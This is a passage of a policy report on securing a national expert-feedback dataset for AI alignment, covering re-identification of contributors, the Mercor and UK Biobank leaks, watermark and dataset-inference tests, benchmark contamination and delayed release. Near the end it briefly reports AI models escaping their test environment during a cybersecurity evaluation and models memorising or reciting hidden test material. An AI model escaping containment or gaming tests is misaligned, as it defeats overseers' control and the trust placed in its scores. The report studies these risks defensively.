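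Wen and Li tested paraphrasing and false details on 143 of their invented interviews. In each one, at least one model had already identified the person. Without protection, the models named the person 75% of the time on average. Removing names and similar details reduced this to 62%, and then paraphrasing the text reduced it to 46%. Paraphrasing disguises a writer's style but leaves the facts and the argument unchanged.

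Replacing true details with false ones reduced the average to 34%, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. A sponsor could safely change a contributor's home town, but changing a drug or a dose would teach models false medical information.

Later models may also get past a defence that works today, and records already published with that defence would stay exposed. In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42% of the unprotected interviews, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting.

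Cutting users off from the internet would help only partly. Three models that anyone can download named 15% to 28% of the 822 people without searching the web, from what they had learned in training.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only defence here with a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise so that the result would be almost as likely if any one person's data were different or missing. Formally, a method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and any set of results *S*,

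P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) is in *S*).

A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 10 it is about 22,000. The guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's skill or on what else they know, so better AI doesn't weaken it.

Differential privacy suits statistics much better than text. Suppose the sponsor wants to publish how many of 500 experts preferred answer B. With ε = 1, the standard method changes the count by about one on average, which hardly matters in a group that large. If only three experts had voted, the same change would make the result nearly useless.

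The sponsor could protect individual rankings by reversing some at random. To achieve ε = 1 for one ranking, it would reverse the answer 27% of the time. With ε = 3, it would do so about 5% of the time. The ε values for one person's rankings add up, so an expert who supplied hundreds would need far more noise for the same overall protection. A reward model can learn from somewhat noisy data, but paying specialists for accuracy and then reversing a quarter of their answers makes little sense.

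Differential privacy works worst for written reasons. The rewriting method in the table applies its guarantee to each word or part of a word, and these ε values also add up. A 29-word comment, the average length in PRISM, would have a total ε of at least 290 at the strong setting, which is far too high for the formal guarantee to be meaningful. Even so, that setting destroyed all the useful information. A sponsor therefore can't have both readable explanations and meaningful differential privacy for them.

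### Grouping experts and storing identities separately

The sponsor can also publish less about each contributor. It might replace "clinical pharmacology" with "medicine", or release a combination of details only if at least 20 experts share it. Users would then find it harder to tell whether a kidney question had gone to a kidney specialist or a dermatologist.

Storing names, qualifications and payment details in a separate system, run by different staff, barely affects data quality. It protects experts if someone steals the main dataset, unless their own writing identifies them. The sponsor could also give each expert a new code for every batch of work, so that readers couldn't easily gather all the notes by an expert such as P-0417. But readers then couldn't tell whether a few people had supplied most of the data, as happened at one stage of Anthropic's project, so the sponsor would have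 to run such checks for them. A style-matching model like the one that recognised crowdworkers might still group some of the notes by author.

### Credit and proof of expertise

Many experts want recognition, and an academic may need it for promotion. A public list of contributors would be an easy way to provide it, but it would also help attackers. Lermen and colleagues note that matching gets easier as the number of candidates falls. If the sponsor named the 40 pharmacologists who had contributed, an attacker would have 40 candidates instead of 1,000, and the clues in the earlier example would usually narrow them to one.

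A private certificate would avoid this, because the expert could show it to an employer or a promotion committee without appearing on any public list. Experts who prefer public credit could still choose it, as long as they understood that readers might then connect them with particular notes. The sponsor shouldn't offer that choice to a chemist who explains why a route to a nerve agent fails, because a criminal or a foreign government might try to find them.

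Users also need some evidence that anonymous experts have the qualifications they claim. The sponsor could check professional licences itself and publish only each expert's field, years of experience (as a broad range) and score on a screening test. Users would have to trust those checks, so an independent auditor should compare a sample of records with the experts' real identities. The auditor could also look for people who had lied about their qualifications or worked for a rival.

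Li and colleagues recommend testing data against several attacking models before release and telling participants about the remaining risk. For a national dataset, the sponsor could run those tests on each expert's records and show the expert the results. If an agent named the pharmacologist, they could ask for a rewrite, keep the notes under restricted access or accept being named.

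## What can be done once the data has leaked or been misused?

In March 2026 hackers stole data from Mercor, which sells training data made by experts. Eight months later, Mercor has not published a full account of what they took, and no court appears to have ruled on whether it must compensate the experts. A national sponsor would probably be in a similar position after a leak. It could bar careless users and sometimes prove that a developer had trained a model on its records. But it could rarely get the data back, and it would have little power over a rival abroad.

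### The Mercor breach

The attackers reached Mercor through software that other people had written:

1. A group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a scanner that developers use to check code for security flaws.
2. The system that builds LiteLLM, a free tool for connecting applications to AI services, automatically installed the tampered scanner. This let the group publish software under LiteLLM's name.
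3. On 24 March the group released two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and access keys from computers that installed them. They stayed online for about 40 minutes.
4. Mercor used LiteLLM, and the malicious code let an intruder into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March.

TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* gives the date of the release, and Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) gives the dates of the intrusion. Mercor was one of many victims. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports a security company's estimate of the number exposed, which nobody has independently verified.

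Lapsus$, a gang known for extortion, said it had Mercor's data and put the total at up to four terabytes. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, as Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported. The samples suggest that the gang had some real data, but they don't establish how much. The table separates what Mercor has confirmed from what others have claimed:

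| Subject | What Mercor confirmed | What attackers, plaintiffs or unconfirmed reports claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | The intruder downloaded data | About four terabytes |
| People | A "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | More than 40,000 people |
| Personal details | Sensitive information, which varied by person | Social Security numbers, identity documents and interview videos |
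| Customers | Very limited effect | Training datasets and details of secret AI projects |

Mercor's account of the experts and customers comes from its 25 June statement (Mercor, 2026), in which it also reported no evidence of fraud. Both figures for the number of people may be right, since 40,000 is less than 1% of five million.

Besides personal data, the files stolen from Mercor may have revealed how AI companies choose their data, instruct their raters and train their models, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Because Mercor worked for several competitors, one breach could expose all of them. A contractor for a national dataset would hold similar material, including the rating guidelines and the methods for catching careless experts.

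Meta stopped its projects with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated the breach. OpenAI kept its projects running and checked whether the attackers had obtained its training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta later ended the relationship. But Mercor said in a June statement that all frontier laboratories had increased their work with it, which is consistent with Meta's departure only if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier laboratory.

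The breach doesn't seem to have done Mercor much commercial harm. Dina reported that Mercor was seeking a valuation of $20 billion, double its value before the attack. A sponsor therefore can't rely on fear of lost business to make a contractor careful. The sponsor would need to put security duties in the contract, with penalties for breaking them.

### What the experts might recover

Contractors had filed at least seven class actions against Mercor by 23 April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. One suit alleges that it failed to encrypt sensitive data or require a second proof of identity at login. ComplianceHub.Wiki describes a broader case in Texas that also names the company behind LiteLLM and a compliance firm called Delve. The plaintiffs allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports and that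 LiteLLM got its security certificates through Delve. If that is true, the certificates did not show that LiteLLM was secure, and a sponsor should ask contractors for the audit evidence itself.

The Texas suit also alleges that Mercor required contractors to run software that took random screenshots of their computers, capturing medical information and other companies' secrets. A doctor working on a national dataset might have a patient's file open in another window. The sponsor should find another way to check hours worked, so that there are no screenshots to leak.

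Even if the plaintiffs are right, most of them may receive little. Mercor's agreement with its workers requires disputes to go to private arbitration, according to ClaimsHero, a site that recruits claimants and plans to bring many individual cases instead of a class action. Federal judges in northern California, where contractors filed most of the suits, have enforced such clauses. They sent claims over a leak that affected 75,000 Tesla workers to arbitration (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Breach Litigation Over Staff Data Leak Sent to Arbitration*, 2025) and ruled similarly on Dropbox users (Mealey's, *Dropbox Users Must Arbitrate Data Breach Claims After Reconsideration Is Denied*, 2026).

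People who stay in court may recover little. In a case about a breach at the software company Accellion, a California judge let the victims sue as a group only for nominal damages, according to Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit*. ComplianceHub.Wiki cites a survey of settlements from 2018 to 2021 in which victims typically received $1 to $5 each. At that rate, 40,000 people would share $40,000 to $200,000, though the sensitivity of the Mercor data could raise the amount.

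Government breaches have had similar results. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken records on about 22 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances. The government and its contractor settled for $63 million in 2022, less than $3 per person affected. Only people who could prove a financial loss could claim, and each received at least $700.

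The pharmacologist behind P-0417 would probably have no such loss. The leak might anger an employer or show colleagues what the pharmacologist thought of their work, and it is hard to put a monetary value on either harm. A sponsor could promise a fixed payment to any expert whose identity it exposed. Experts would then not have to prove harm, and the sponsor would have a financial reason to protect their files.

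### A leak by approved researchers

UK Biobank holds health and genetic data, without names, on 500,000 British volunteers, and has approved more than 20,000 scientists to use it. In April 2026 sellers offered the data on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. People at three institutions with approved access, not hackers, had taken the data out, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Health Data Listed for Sale on China's Alibaba After Breach* (2026).

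An anonymous person, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank about a listing that offered its data for sale, and the charity's staff then found two more. After an investigation, UK Biobank (2026) reported that in one case a postgraduate at the Second Xiangya Hospital, who was not registered on the approved project, had used a colleague's login to export the data. The charity believes that nobody bought any of the data.

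More careful vetting might not have prevented this, because the hospital's project was genuine and the registered researcher had passed the checks. The student got in with a borrowed password, and the research platform then allowed the export. A login tied to a physical device would have made the password harder to share, and a stricter enclave would have blocked the export.

British and Chinese officials worked with Alibaba to remove listings for British health records before any sale, according to *Open data is key to genomics research* (2026). This is encouraging, but cooperation was easy in this case because the Chinese government gained nothing from a student selling the records. The government might be less helpful if one of China's leading AI companies had the data.

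UK Biobank suspended the three institutions and then closed the platform to everyone. Its *A message to our participants* announced a strict size limit on exported files and daily checks of all exports. The platform was still closed when the investigators published their report in June, and UK Biobank's *A message for researchers* acknowledged the problems this caused. UK Biobank accepted all nine of the report's recommendations, but the campaign group medConfidential called the investigation "neither comprehensive nor forensic" in *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*.

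A national sponsor would have to decide before any leak whether to suspend one team, one institution or all users. If records stay useful for a year, a two-month closure would take a sixth of that time from every innocent user. Limits on file size would protect an alignment dataset only in part, because they would stop someone from exporting 200,000 comparisons at once but not from copying the chemist's note about a nerve agent, which is short enough to fit in a text message.

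### How copies outlast the original

Withdrawing a dataset doesn't stop people from using it. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images of people. The owners had withdrawn two of them in 2019 after criticism over privacy. One was MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's set of about 10 million photos of nearly 100,000 people, and the other was DukeMTMC, camera footage of more than 2,000 people on a university campus.

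Two withdrawn photo datasets remained widely available on file-sharing sites and inside other datasets, and researchers used them hundreds of times in papers published months after the withdrawal. Before the withdrawal, some researchers had cleaned or relabelled the images and released the result under a new name, so a person could download withdrawn photos without realising it. Peng and colleagues criticised the withdrawals as unclear. People who already have the data can't tell from a missing web page whether they should stop using it.

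UK Biobank's more recent case involves data that was never public. Journals and funders increasingly require scientists to publish their code, and some scientists accidentally uploaded participants' data along with their code to the code-sharing site GitHub. UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025. *Confidential health records from UK BioBank project exposed online*, a Guardian investigation republished by Lead Pakistan, reports that GitHub complied but much of the data was still online. In *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, the privacy researcher Cynddl counted 110 notices by April 2026, aimed at 197 code collections by 170 developers.

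Preventing leaks takes less work than sending notices after them. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* now requires researchers to run a checking tool before they post code, with permanent bans as a possible penalty. A national sponsor could supply a similar tool on the day it opened access. A US agency would especially need one, because the notices to GitHub relied on copyright, which in the United States doesn't cover records written by federal employees.

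LAION, a German non-profit, found a partial solution that lets honest users clean their own copies. In December 2023 it withdrew LAION-5B, a huge index of images on the web, after Stanford researchers found that the index included links to child abuse material. Eight months later it published a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed. People who held the old index or a dataset built from it could compare the two versions of the index and delete the same entries.

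A sponsor that later found a batch of wrong medical advice could publish the identifiers of the faulty records. It shouldn't do this for dangerous records, because the list would show anyone with a leaked copy where to find them.

### Detecting a model trained on the data

A leaked file on a public website is easy to recognise, but when a developer trains on a stolen copy in private, the only outside evidence may be how the finished model behaves. Researchers have developed several ways to look for such evidence.

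A marker string is a long random code that the owner puts in every file. BIG-bench, a public collection of AI tests, includes one so that developers can find the test questions and leave them out of training data. Even so, OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accidentally mixed parts of BIG-bench into GPT-4's training data. A model that can complete a random 32-character code has almost certainly trained on text that contained it. But a thief can delete the code in seconds, so owners will mostly catch careless developers this way.

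Watermarked wording is harder to remove because it consists of many small word choices. Software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists, then writes text that uses words from one list slightly more often. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can detect the bias by counting the words from that list. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) found that a model trained on such text picks up the same bias, which can be detected with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked. The method is harder to use for expert feedback because software must choose the words, so a pharmacologist would have to check every rewritten note for changes in meaning.

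Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular item. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to the text, which tends to be higher for sentences it has trained on. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that most such tests barely beat random guessing on these models, because they usually see each item only once or a few times and unseen text often resembles what they have seen. Any model is likely to assign a high probability to "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure", for example, even if it never trained on that sentence.

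Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a dataset by combining weak evidence from many records. The tester compares the model's results on hundreds of suspect records with its results on similar records that the owner never released. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) used this method to identify text that models had been trained on, with no false positives in their experiments.

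### Why most of these tests would not convince a court

Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr argued in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that most of these tests lack a valid false-positive rate, the chance of accusing a developer who never used the data. Measuring that rate directly would require copies of the same model trained without the data. Only the developer can make these, and training even one could cost many millions of dollars.

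Testers usually compare the suspect records with records the model could not have seen, often because they were written later. The two groups may then differ for reasons unrelated to training. Suppose the sponsor compares notes from 2026 with unreleased notes from 2027. The later notes mention newer drugs, so a model finished in 2026 would predict them less accurately even if it had never seen either set. The sponsor would then wrongly conclude that the developer had trained on the 2026 notes.

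A sponsor can avoid the problem if it plans the test before releasing anything. It would do the following:

1. Prepare two equivalent wordings for each of 1,000 written reasons, such as "Ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect" and "Ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective". An expert confirms that they mean the same.
2. Toss a coin for each pair, release the wording it selects and keep the other secret.
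3. Lodge a sealed record of the results with an independent body, so that nobody can accuse the sponsor of choosing them afterwards.
4. Ask the suspect model how probable it finds each wording, and count how often it favours the released one.

A model that never saw the data should favour the released wording about 500 times. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × ½ × ½), or about 15.8. This holds even if the model has a strong preference for plain English, because the coin was equally likely to pick the plainer or the fancier wording. The table gives the approximate chance that an innocent model would reach each count:

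| Times the model favours the released wording | Standard deviations above 500 | Chance of a count at least this high without training on the data |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1.3 | 10% |
| 540 | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| 560 | 3.8 | 0.007% |

If the model favoured the released wording on 560 of 1,000 items, the one-sided *p*-value would be about 0.00007. That would be strong evidence, even though the rate is only 56%. With 250 items, the same rate would give a *p*-value of about 0.03, which is too weak for a serious accusation.

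The sponsor would also have to allow for the number of models it tests. If it tested 100 innocent models and accused any that reached 540, it would have about a 44% chance of making at least one false accusation. With a threshold of 560, the chance would be less than 1%.

In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) tried a version of this design. They used software to write several watermarked versions of test questions, released one and kept the rest private. They could detect that a model had trained on the released versions even when these appeared only once and made up less than 0.001% of its training text.

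### Tracing a leak to one user

Under allies-only or restricted access, the sponsor could toss the coins separately for each laboratory, so that each received a slightly different copy. If a file then appeared online, it would match the copy it came from on all 1,000 items and any other laboratory's copy on about 500.

Two laboratories might try to hide the source of a leak by mixing their copies. Their copies would have the same wording for about 500 items, so the mixed file would have to include those wordings. If they chose at random between their versions of the other 500, the file would match each laboratory's copy on about 750 items. That is nearly 16 standard deviations above the number expected for an uninvolved laboratory, so the sponsor could identify both.

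Giving each recipient a distinct copy lets the sponsor trace a leak to one recipient's copy, but doesn't identify who leaked it. The student in the UK Biobank case had used a colleague's login, and the intruder at Mercor had stolen keys. The sponsor would need access records to tell whether a laboratory had leaked the data dishonestly or had it stolen. Distinct copies are impossible under open release, where everyone downloads the same file.

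### How a developer could escape detection

The wording test requires the model's probabilities. Anyone can calculate these for a model they have downloaded, but most commercial services don't provide them for text that a customer supplies. The sponsor could instead repeatedly ask the model to choose between the wordings, but this would probably require many more items. The data use agreement could require vetted users to let an auditor run the test.

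Paraphrasing is a bigger problem. A developer could have an AI model reword every record before training, which would remove most of the evidence but keep the pharmacology. The sponsor could also randomise harmless details, such as whether an invented patient is 61 or 64, which are more likely to survive rewording. It shouldn't randomise doses or drug names, since half the records might then be wrong.

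How easily preference data can be detected in a model also depends on the training method. Direct preference optimisation trains the assistant on the experts' text itself, while RLHF may use that text to train only the reward model. Consistent with this, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, found preference data easier to detect in models trained with direct preference optimisation than in models trained with RLHF.

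A model could also repeat some of the experts' phrases even if its developer had never had access to the data. This could happen if a Chinese laboratory distilled an American model that had trained on the records. A high count would then show that the records had influenced the model, but not that anyone had stolen them. More often, distillation would leave too little evidence for the test to detect, so a negative result doesn't clear anyone.

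### Whom each remedy reaches

What the sponsor can do with its evidence depends on where the user is and whether they signed an agreement. The table compares a licensee in the sponsor's own country, a laboratory in a partner country that signed the same agreement, and a rival developer that signed nothing:

| Remedy | Domestic licensee | Allied laboratory | Foreign rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending access | Immediate | Immediate | No effect, since it has no account |
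| Damages under the agreement | Available in local courts | Available, ideally through arbitration | None |
| Trade-secret claim | Possible if the data was secret | Possible, partly under local law | Possible, but hard to collect |
| Sanctions | Not designed for this | Legally possible but politically costly | The main tool |
| Order to delete models | Enforceable, with inspections | Depends on the agreement and local courts | Practically unenforceable |

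Ending access is the quickest remedy and often the most effective, because a university that depends on next year's records has a lot to lose. But it doesn't affect the copies a user already has, and suspending a whole institution, as UK Biobank did, also punishes innocent colleagues.

Damages are hard to get because a contract claim normally compensates for financial loss, and a sponsor that gives its data away has no lost sales. The agreement could set a sum in advance, such as the cost of replacing the leaked test questions, but US courts won't enforce a sum that amounts to a punishment. An arbitration clause would help against laboratories abroad, because more than 170 countries have joined a treaty that requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards. China is one of them, so a Chinese university that had signed an agreement would be easier to pursue than a Chinese company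 that had not.

A data owner can bring a trade-secret claim even against people who never signed an agreement. In 2024 a US appeals court upheld more than $400 million in trade-secret damages against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker whose engineers had taken source code from Motorola. American law applied to Hytera's worldwide sales because the company had promoted the products at US trade shows. A Chinese AI company that sells its models to American customers might be in a similar position.

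The sponsor would still have to show that the data was secret and that the secrecy had economic value, which may be hard to show for a public body that charges nothing. It would have no trade secret claim under open release. Companies in the industry use trade secret law against each other. Scale AI sued Mercor in September 2025, alleging that a former employee stole documents while Mercor was recruiting them.

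US authorities have sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. The FTC acted because Everalbum had misled consumers, so the same remedy wouldn't automatically apply to a laboratory that broke a data use agreement. Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books required it to destroy the pirated files, but not its models. A sponsor that wants the power to demand deletion of models should write that power into the agreement and specify which models it covers.

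Deletion does not remove copies outside the company. If an allied laboratory trained an open-weight model on the records and published it, a court could order the laboratory to take the model down, but thousands of people might already have it.

The US government's main option against a foreign rival is sanctions. The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which stops American firms from supplying it with controlled goods such as advanced chips without a licence. A January 2023 law also directs the president to sanction foreigners who knowingly take part in significant thefts of American trade secrets. Officials can act on intelligence they would never show a court, so they don't need a statistical test.

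Sanctions raise a rival's costs but may not stop it. The US Commerce Department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025, but the company was still releasing new models in June 2026. Many leading Chinese laboratories already have limited access to American chips, so the threat of losing that access may not deter them much.

The chance of being caught matters as much as the penalty. Suppose stealing the data saves a company $10 million, near the top of the earlier estimate for paying Chinese professionals to produce a similar number of comparisons. If the company has a 5% chance of facing a penalty, the penalty must exceed $200 million to make the theft unprofitable on average. A domestic licensee that lets auditors test its models might face a 50% chance, so a penalty of just over $20 million would be enough.

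### Limiting the damage

The sponsor should stop reporting scores on a held-out test set as soon as it learns the set has leaked, and can replace the set if it has kept spare questions. It can also warn the experts, some of whom would need to know within days what was taken, such as an engineer who had described an employer's security flaw. Mercor emailed its experts about the incident in early April but did not tell them which of their details the intruder had taken until late June, almost three months after the intrusion ended.

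A leak can also weaken the case for restrictions. If a rival already has the ordinary training records, withholding them from a university in Brazil no longer protects the sponsor's lead, and the sponsor might as well let everyone use them. The sponsor would still need the experts' permission first. Dangerous notes should stay restricted even after a foreign government has obtained them, because most criminals and terrorists would still not have them.

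## Can different parts of the dataset carry different terms?

A sponsor could publish the ibuprofen correction, keep the chemist's note on a nerve agent in a secure enclave and withhold the test questions from everyone. This would probably work better than one set of terms for the whole dataset, because the records that would most improve safety if published are mostly not the ones that could do the most harm. But someone would have to sort the records, officials might restrict too many of them, and the published records could reveal what is in the restricted ones.

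### Rating each part

The table rates each part on the safety gained by publishing it, the loss to the sponsor if a rival has it, and the harm a leak would do to contributors. The ratings and suggested terms are all judgements. A dagger (†) marks ratings supported by some direct evidence, such as Alibaba's use of OpenAI's labels or the experiments in which AI agents identified scientists.

| Part | Safety gained by publishing | Loss if a rival has it | Harm to contributors | Terms that would fit |
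|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, answers and rankings | Medium † | Medium † | Low | Open, perhaps after a delay |
| Examples of refusal, without dangerous details | Medium | Very low | Low | Open at once |
| Ordinary written reasons | Medium | Medium | Medium † | Open if the expert agrees, otherwise restricted |
| Records containing dangerous information | Negative | Low for a government, high if criminals get it | High | Restricted, in an enclave |
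| Guidelines on what to reward | Medium | Low | None | Open |
| Guidelines on selecting and checking raters | Low | Medium † | None | Allies or vetted users |
| Held-out test set | Negative † | High | Low | Secret until retired |
| Contributor details | Low | Low | High † | Withheld, except for broad statistics |

Questions, answers and rankings share a row because a reward model can't learn from a ranking without the answers. The dangerous records also can't be split, because if the sponsor withheld the chemist's note but published the ranking, readers could still see which route to the nerve agent was more likely to work.

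### Why friendly developers shouldn't see the test questions

A model trained on a test's questions can repeat the answers without being any better at the subject. Suppose a hospital buys an AI medical assistant because it scored 95% on the sponsor's test. If the developer had trained it on the questions, it might still give dangerous advice about drugs the test left out. This could happen by accident, since much training data comes from the web, where people repost published tests.

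*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured the problem in four models from Chinese companies that had been through only the first stage of training. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test that the researchers had not shown them, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in a programming test called HumanEval, including a spelling mistake in one of them.

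ERNIE had the highest average score of the four models across 20 tests, at 85.2%. When the researchers marked every question it had recited as wrong, its average fell to 68.6%, the lowest of the four. DeepSeek's and Tencent's models lost less than two points each. The adjustment is harsh, because ERNIE might have solved some of those questions without memorising them, but the adjustment also misses questions that a model memorised and didn't recite.

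Marking rules can leak too. The same researchers gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro a task that involved harmonising a melody in the style of Bach. When they asked the model to list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden marking software checked, even though the task had never mentioned them. A sponsor should therefore keep the marking rules as secret as the questions. It should also limit how often friendly developers can take the test because, as FrontierMath's critics pointed out, a company can raise its score by testing repeatedly, without training on the questions.

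### The private questions in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a test with both public and private questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected the questions from nearly 1,000 experts in 50 countries. Contributors tried over 70,000 times to write questions that leading models would get wrong, and about 13,000 attempts succeeded. Reviewers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*. The organisers released 2,500 questions and kept others private to check whether models were doing suspiciously well on the public ones.

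OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on *Humanity's Last Exam* when the test came out. By November 2026, the top score on Scale Labs' official leaderboard was 54.8%. Models have improved a great deal, but their developers have also had the questions since early 2025. The *Nature* article lists models released after publication separately for this reason.

Private questions could separate the two effects. Suppose a model has memorised 20% of the public questions and can solve 43.5% of the rest. It would score 54.8% on the public questions (20% + 0.8 × 43.5%) but only 43.5% on equally hard private ones. With 500 private questions, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points, so an 11-point gap would be convincing evidence of memorisation. If the model had memorised only 5% of the public questions, the gap would be about 3 points, which could easily be chance.

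Scale Labs doesn't report results on the private questions, so outsiders can't make this comparison. A national sponsor should publish both scores.

Other tests suggest that the gap varies a lot:

- *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study that built a matching private version of a public test. Some of the 20 models scored up to 16 points higher on the public version.
- In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, most models did better on the 500 public tasks than on the 500 private ones. The largest gap was 9.6 points, but the public tasks may simply have been easier.
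- *GIM* (2026) ranked 47 model set-ups in almost the same order on public and private questions.
- *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, found that models averaged 3.8 points *lower* on its 30 public questions than on its 112 private ones.

*GIM* and *AusClinBench* were new, so their public questions may not have reached many models' training data. Publishing questions probably does little damage at first, but more as new models appear.

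Secrecy makes errors harder to find. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 99 physics questions from the public part of Humanity's Last Exam and classifies 16 of the official answers as wrong or physically impossible. Phan and colleagues themselves estimated from pre-release checks that experts would dispute about 15% of the public answers. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report mistakes and removed the errors they confirmed. Outsiders can't correct questions they can't see, so a sponsor would need to pay other specialists to check its private questions.

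Keeping the questions private also doesn't rule out every misleading score. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, identify four other ways a model can get answers without the ability the test is meant to measure:

- The model has read the source. A secret question based on a published case report is easy for a model that trained on the report.
- The model knows what happened later. Asking it to predict whether regulators will withdraw a drug is pointless if they did so before its training ended.
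- The model has practised the pattern. It may do well on questions in a familiar format and fail when someone changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant detail.
- The model finds the answer during the test, for instance by searching the web or looking through files left on the test computer.

A sponsor could deal with the last of these by running the test on an isolated computer and checking what the model did. Angulo and colleagues warn that isolation can fail, citing an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment. The developer had relaxed the models' safety settings for that test.

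### Releasing the data after a delay

Under delayed release, the sponsor restricts new records for a fixed time, then publishes them. Vetted users could work with the records in the meantime.

The obvious time to publish test questions is when the sponsor retires them. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam did something similar in September 2026, when they moved some private questions into HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they keep updating. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested 20 models on finance questions that the models had probably never seen, because the dataset's creator had kept it off the web until formal publication.

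A national sponsor could retire a fifth of its test questions each year and publish them so that outsiders could check the answers. Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes, or $200 per published question. New questions would cost a national sponsor more, because the prizes did not cover reviewers' time and many contributors received only co-authorship. The sponsor should retire questions at random. If it retired the hardest first, the private questions would be easier than the public ones, and scores on the two sets would no longer be comparable.

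For training records, the right delay depends on how quickly a rival could obtain a substitute. Let *T* be the number of months this would take, *a* the sponsor's gain from each month the rival goes without the data, and *s* the safety lost in each month that outsiders can't use it. Both *a* and *s* are measured in serious accidents, as in the earlier example. A delay of *D* months is then worth

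*a* × (the smaller of *D* and *T*) − *s* × *D*.

If *a* is greater than *s*, the sponsor should wait *T* months and then publish. Otherwise it should publish at once. Waiting longer than *T* never helps, because the rival has its substitute by then and the safety cost keeps growing. The table uses invented numbers, with *T* = 6 and *s* = 0.2:

| Delay | Ordinary corrections (*a* = 0.5) | Examples of refusal (*a* = 0.05) |
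|---|---|---|
| 3 months | +0.9 | −0.45 |
| 6 months | +1.8 | −0.9 |
| 12 months | +0.6 | −2.1 |
| 24 months | −1.8 | −4.5 |

With these numbers, a six-month delay is best for the corrections, and any delay beyond 15 months is worse than no delay. The sponsor should publish the examples of refusal immediately, even if the rival would never find a substitute.

The sponsor won't know *T* exactly. In this example, publishing the corrections a month too early adds 0.3 accidents and publishing a month too late adds 0.2, so a rough estimate is good enough. Giving vetted users early access would reduce *s* and the harm from waiting. If the publication date were fixed in advance, officials who wanted to extend the restriction would have to justify the extension.

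Stafford and colleagues had a different reason for waiting: a small safety improvement may tempt a cautious rival to deploy too early. Publishing in large batches would partly address that. Delaying the note on the nerve agent would not help, because it will be about as dangerous in two years as it is now.

### Access without copies

The sponsor can also let outsiders benefit from the data without giving them the records. For example, it could train a reward model on the experts' judgements and run it on its own computers. A developer would send a question and an answer and get back a score. Developers could use the scores to compare two versions of a model, pick the best of several answers, or carry out RLHF. They would not see the written reasons or anyone's profile.

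Repeated queries could still reveal much of what the experts prefer. A developer could copy the reward model like this:

1. Write 10,000 medical questions and have its own model produce ten answers to each.
2. Send all 100,000 answers to the sponsor's reward model for scoring.
3. Compare the scores of the ten answers to each question. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so this gives 450,000 comparisons.
4. Train a new reward model on those comparisons.

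That is nearly three times as many comparisons as in Anthropic's 2022 collection. The developer would have paid no experts for them, though they would be less informative, because pairs drawn from the same ten answers overlap and the scores include the reward model's mistakes.

A user could also change one word at a time. Suppose an answer that recommends ibuprofen scores higher when the user replaces lisinopril with amlodipine, another blood pressure drug. The user has then learned that the experts probably objected to combining ibuprofen with lisinopril.

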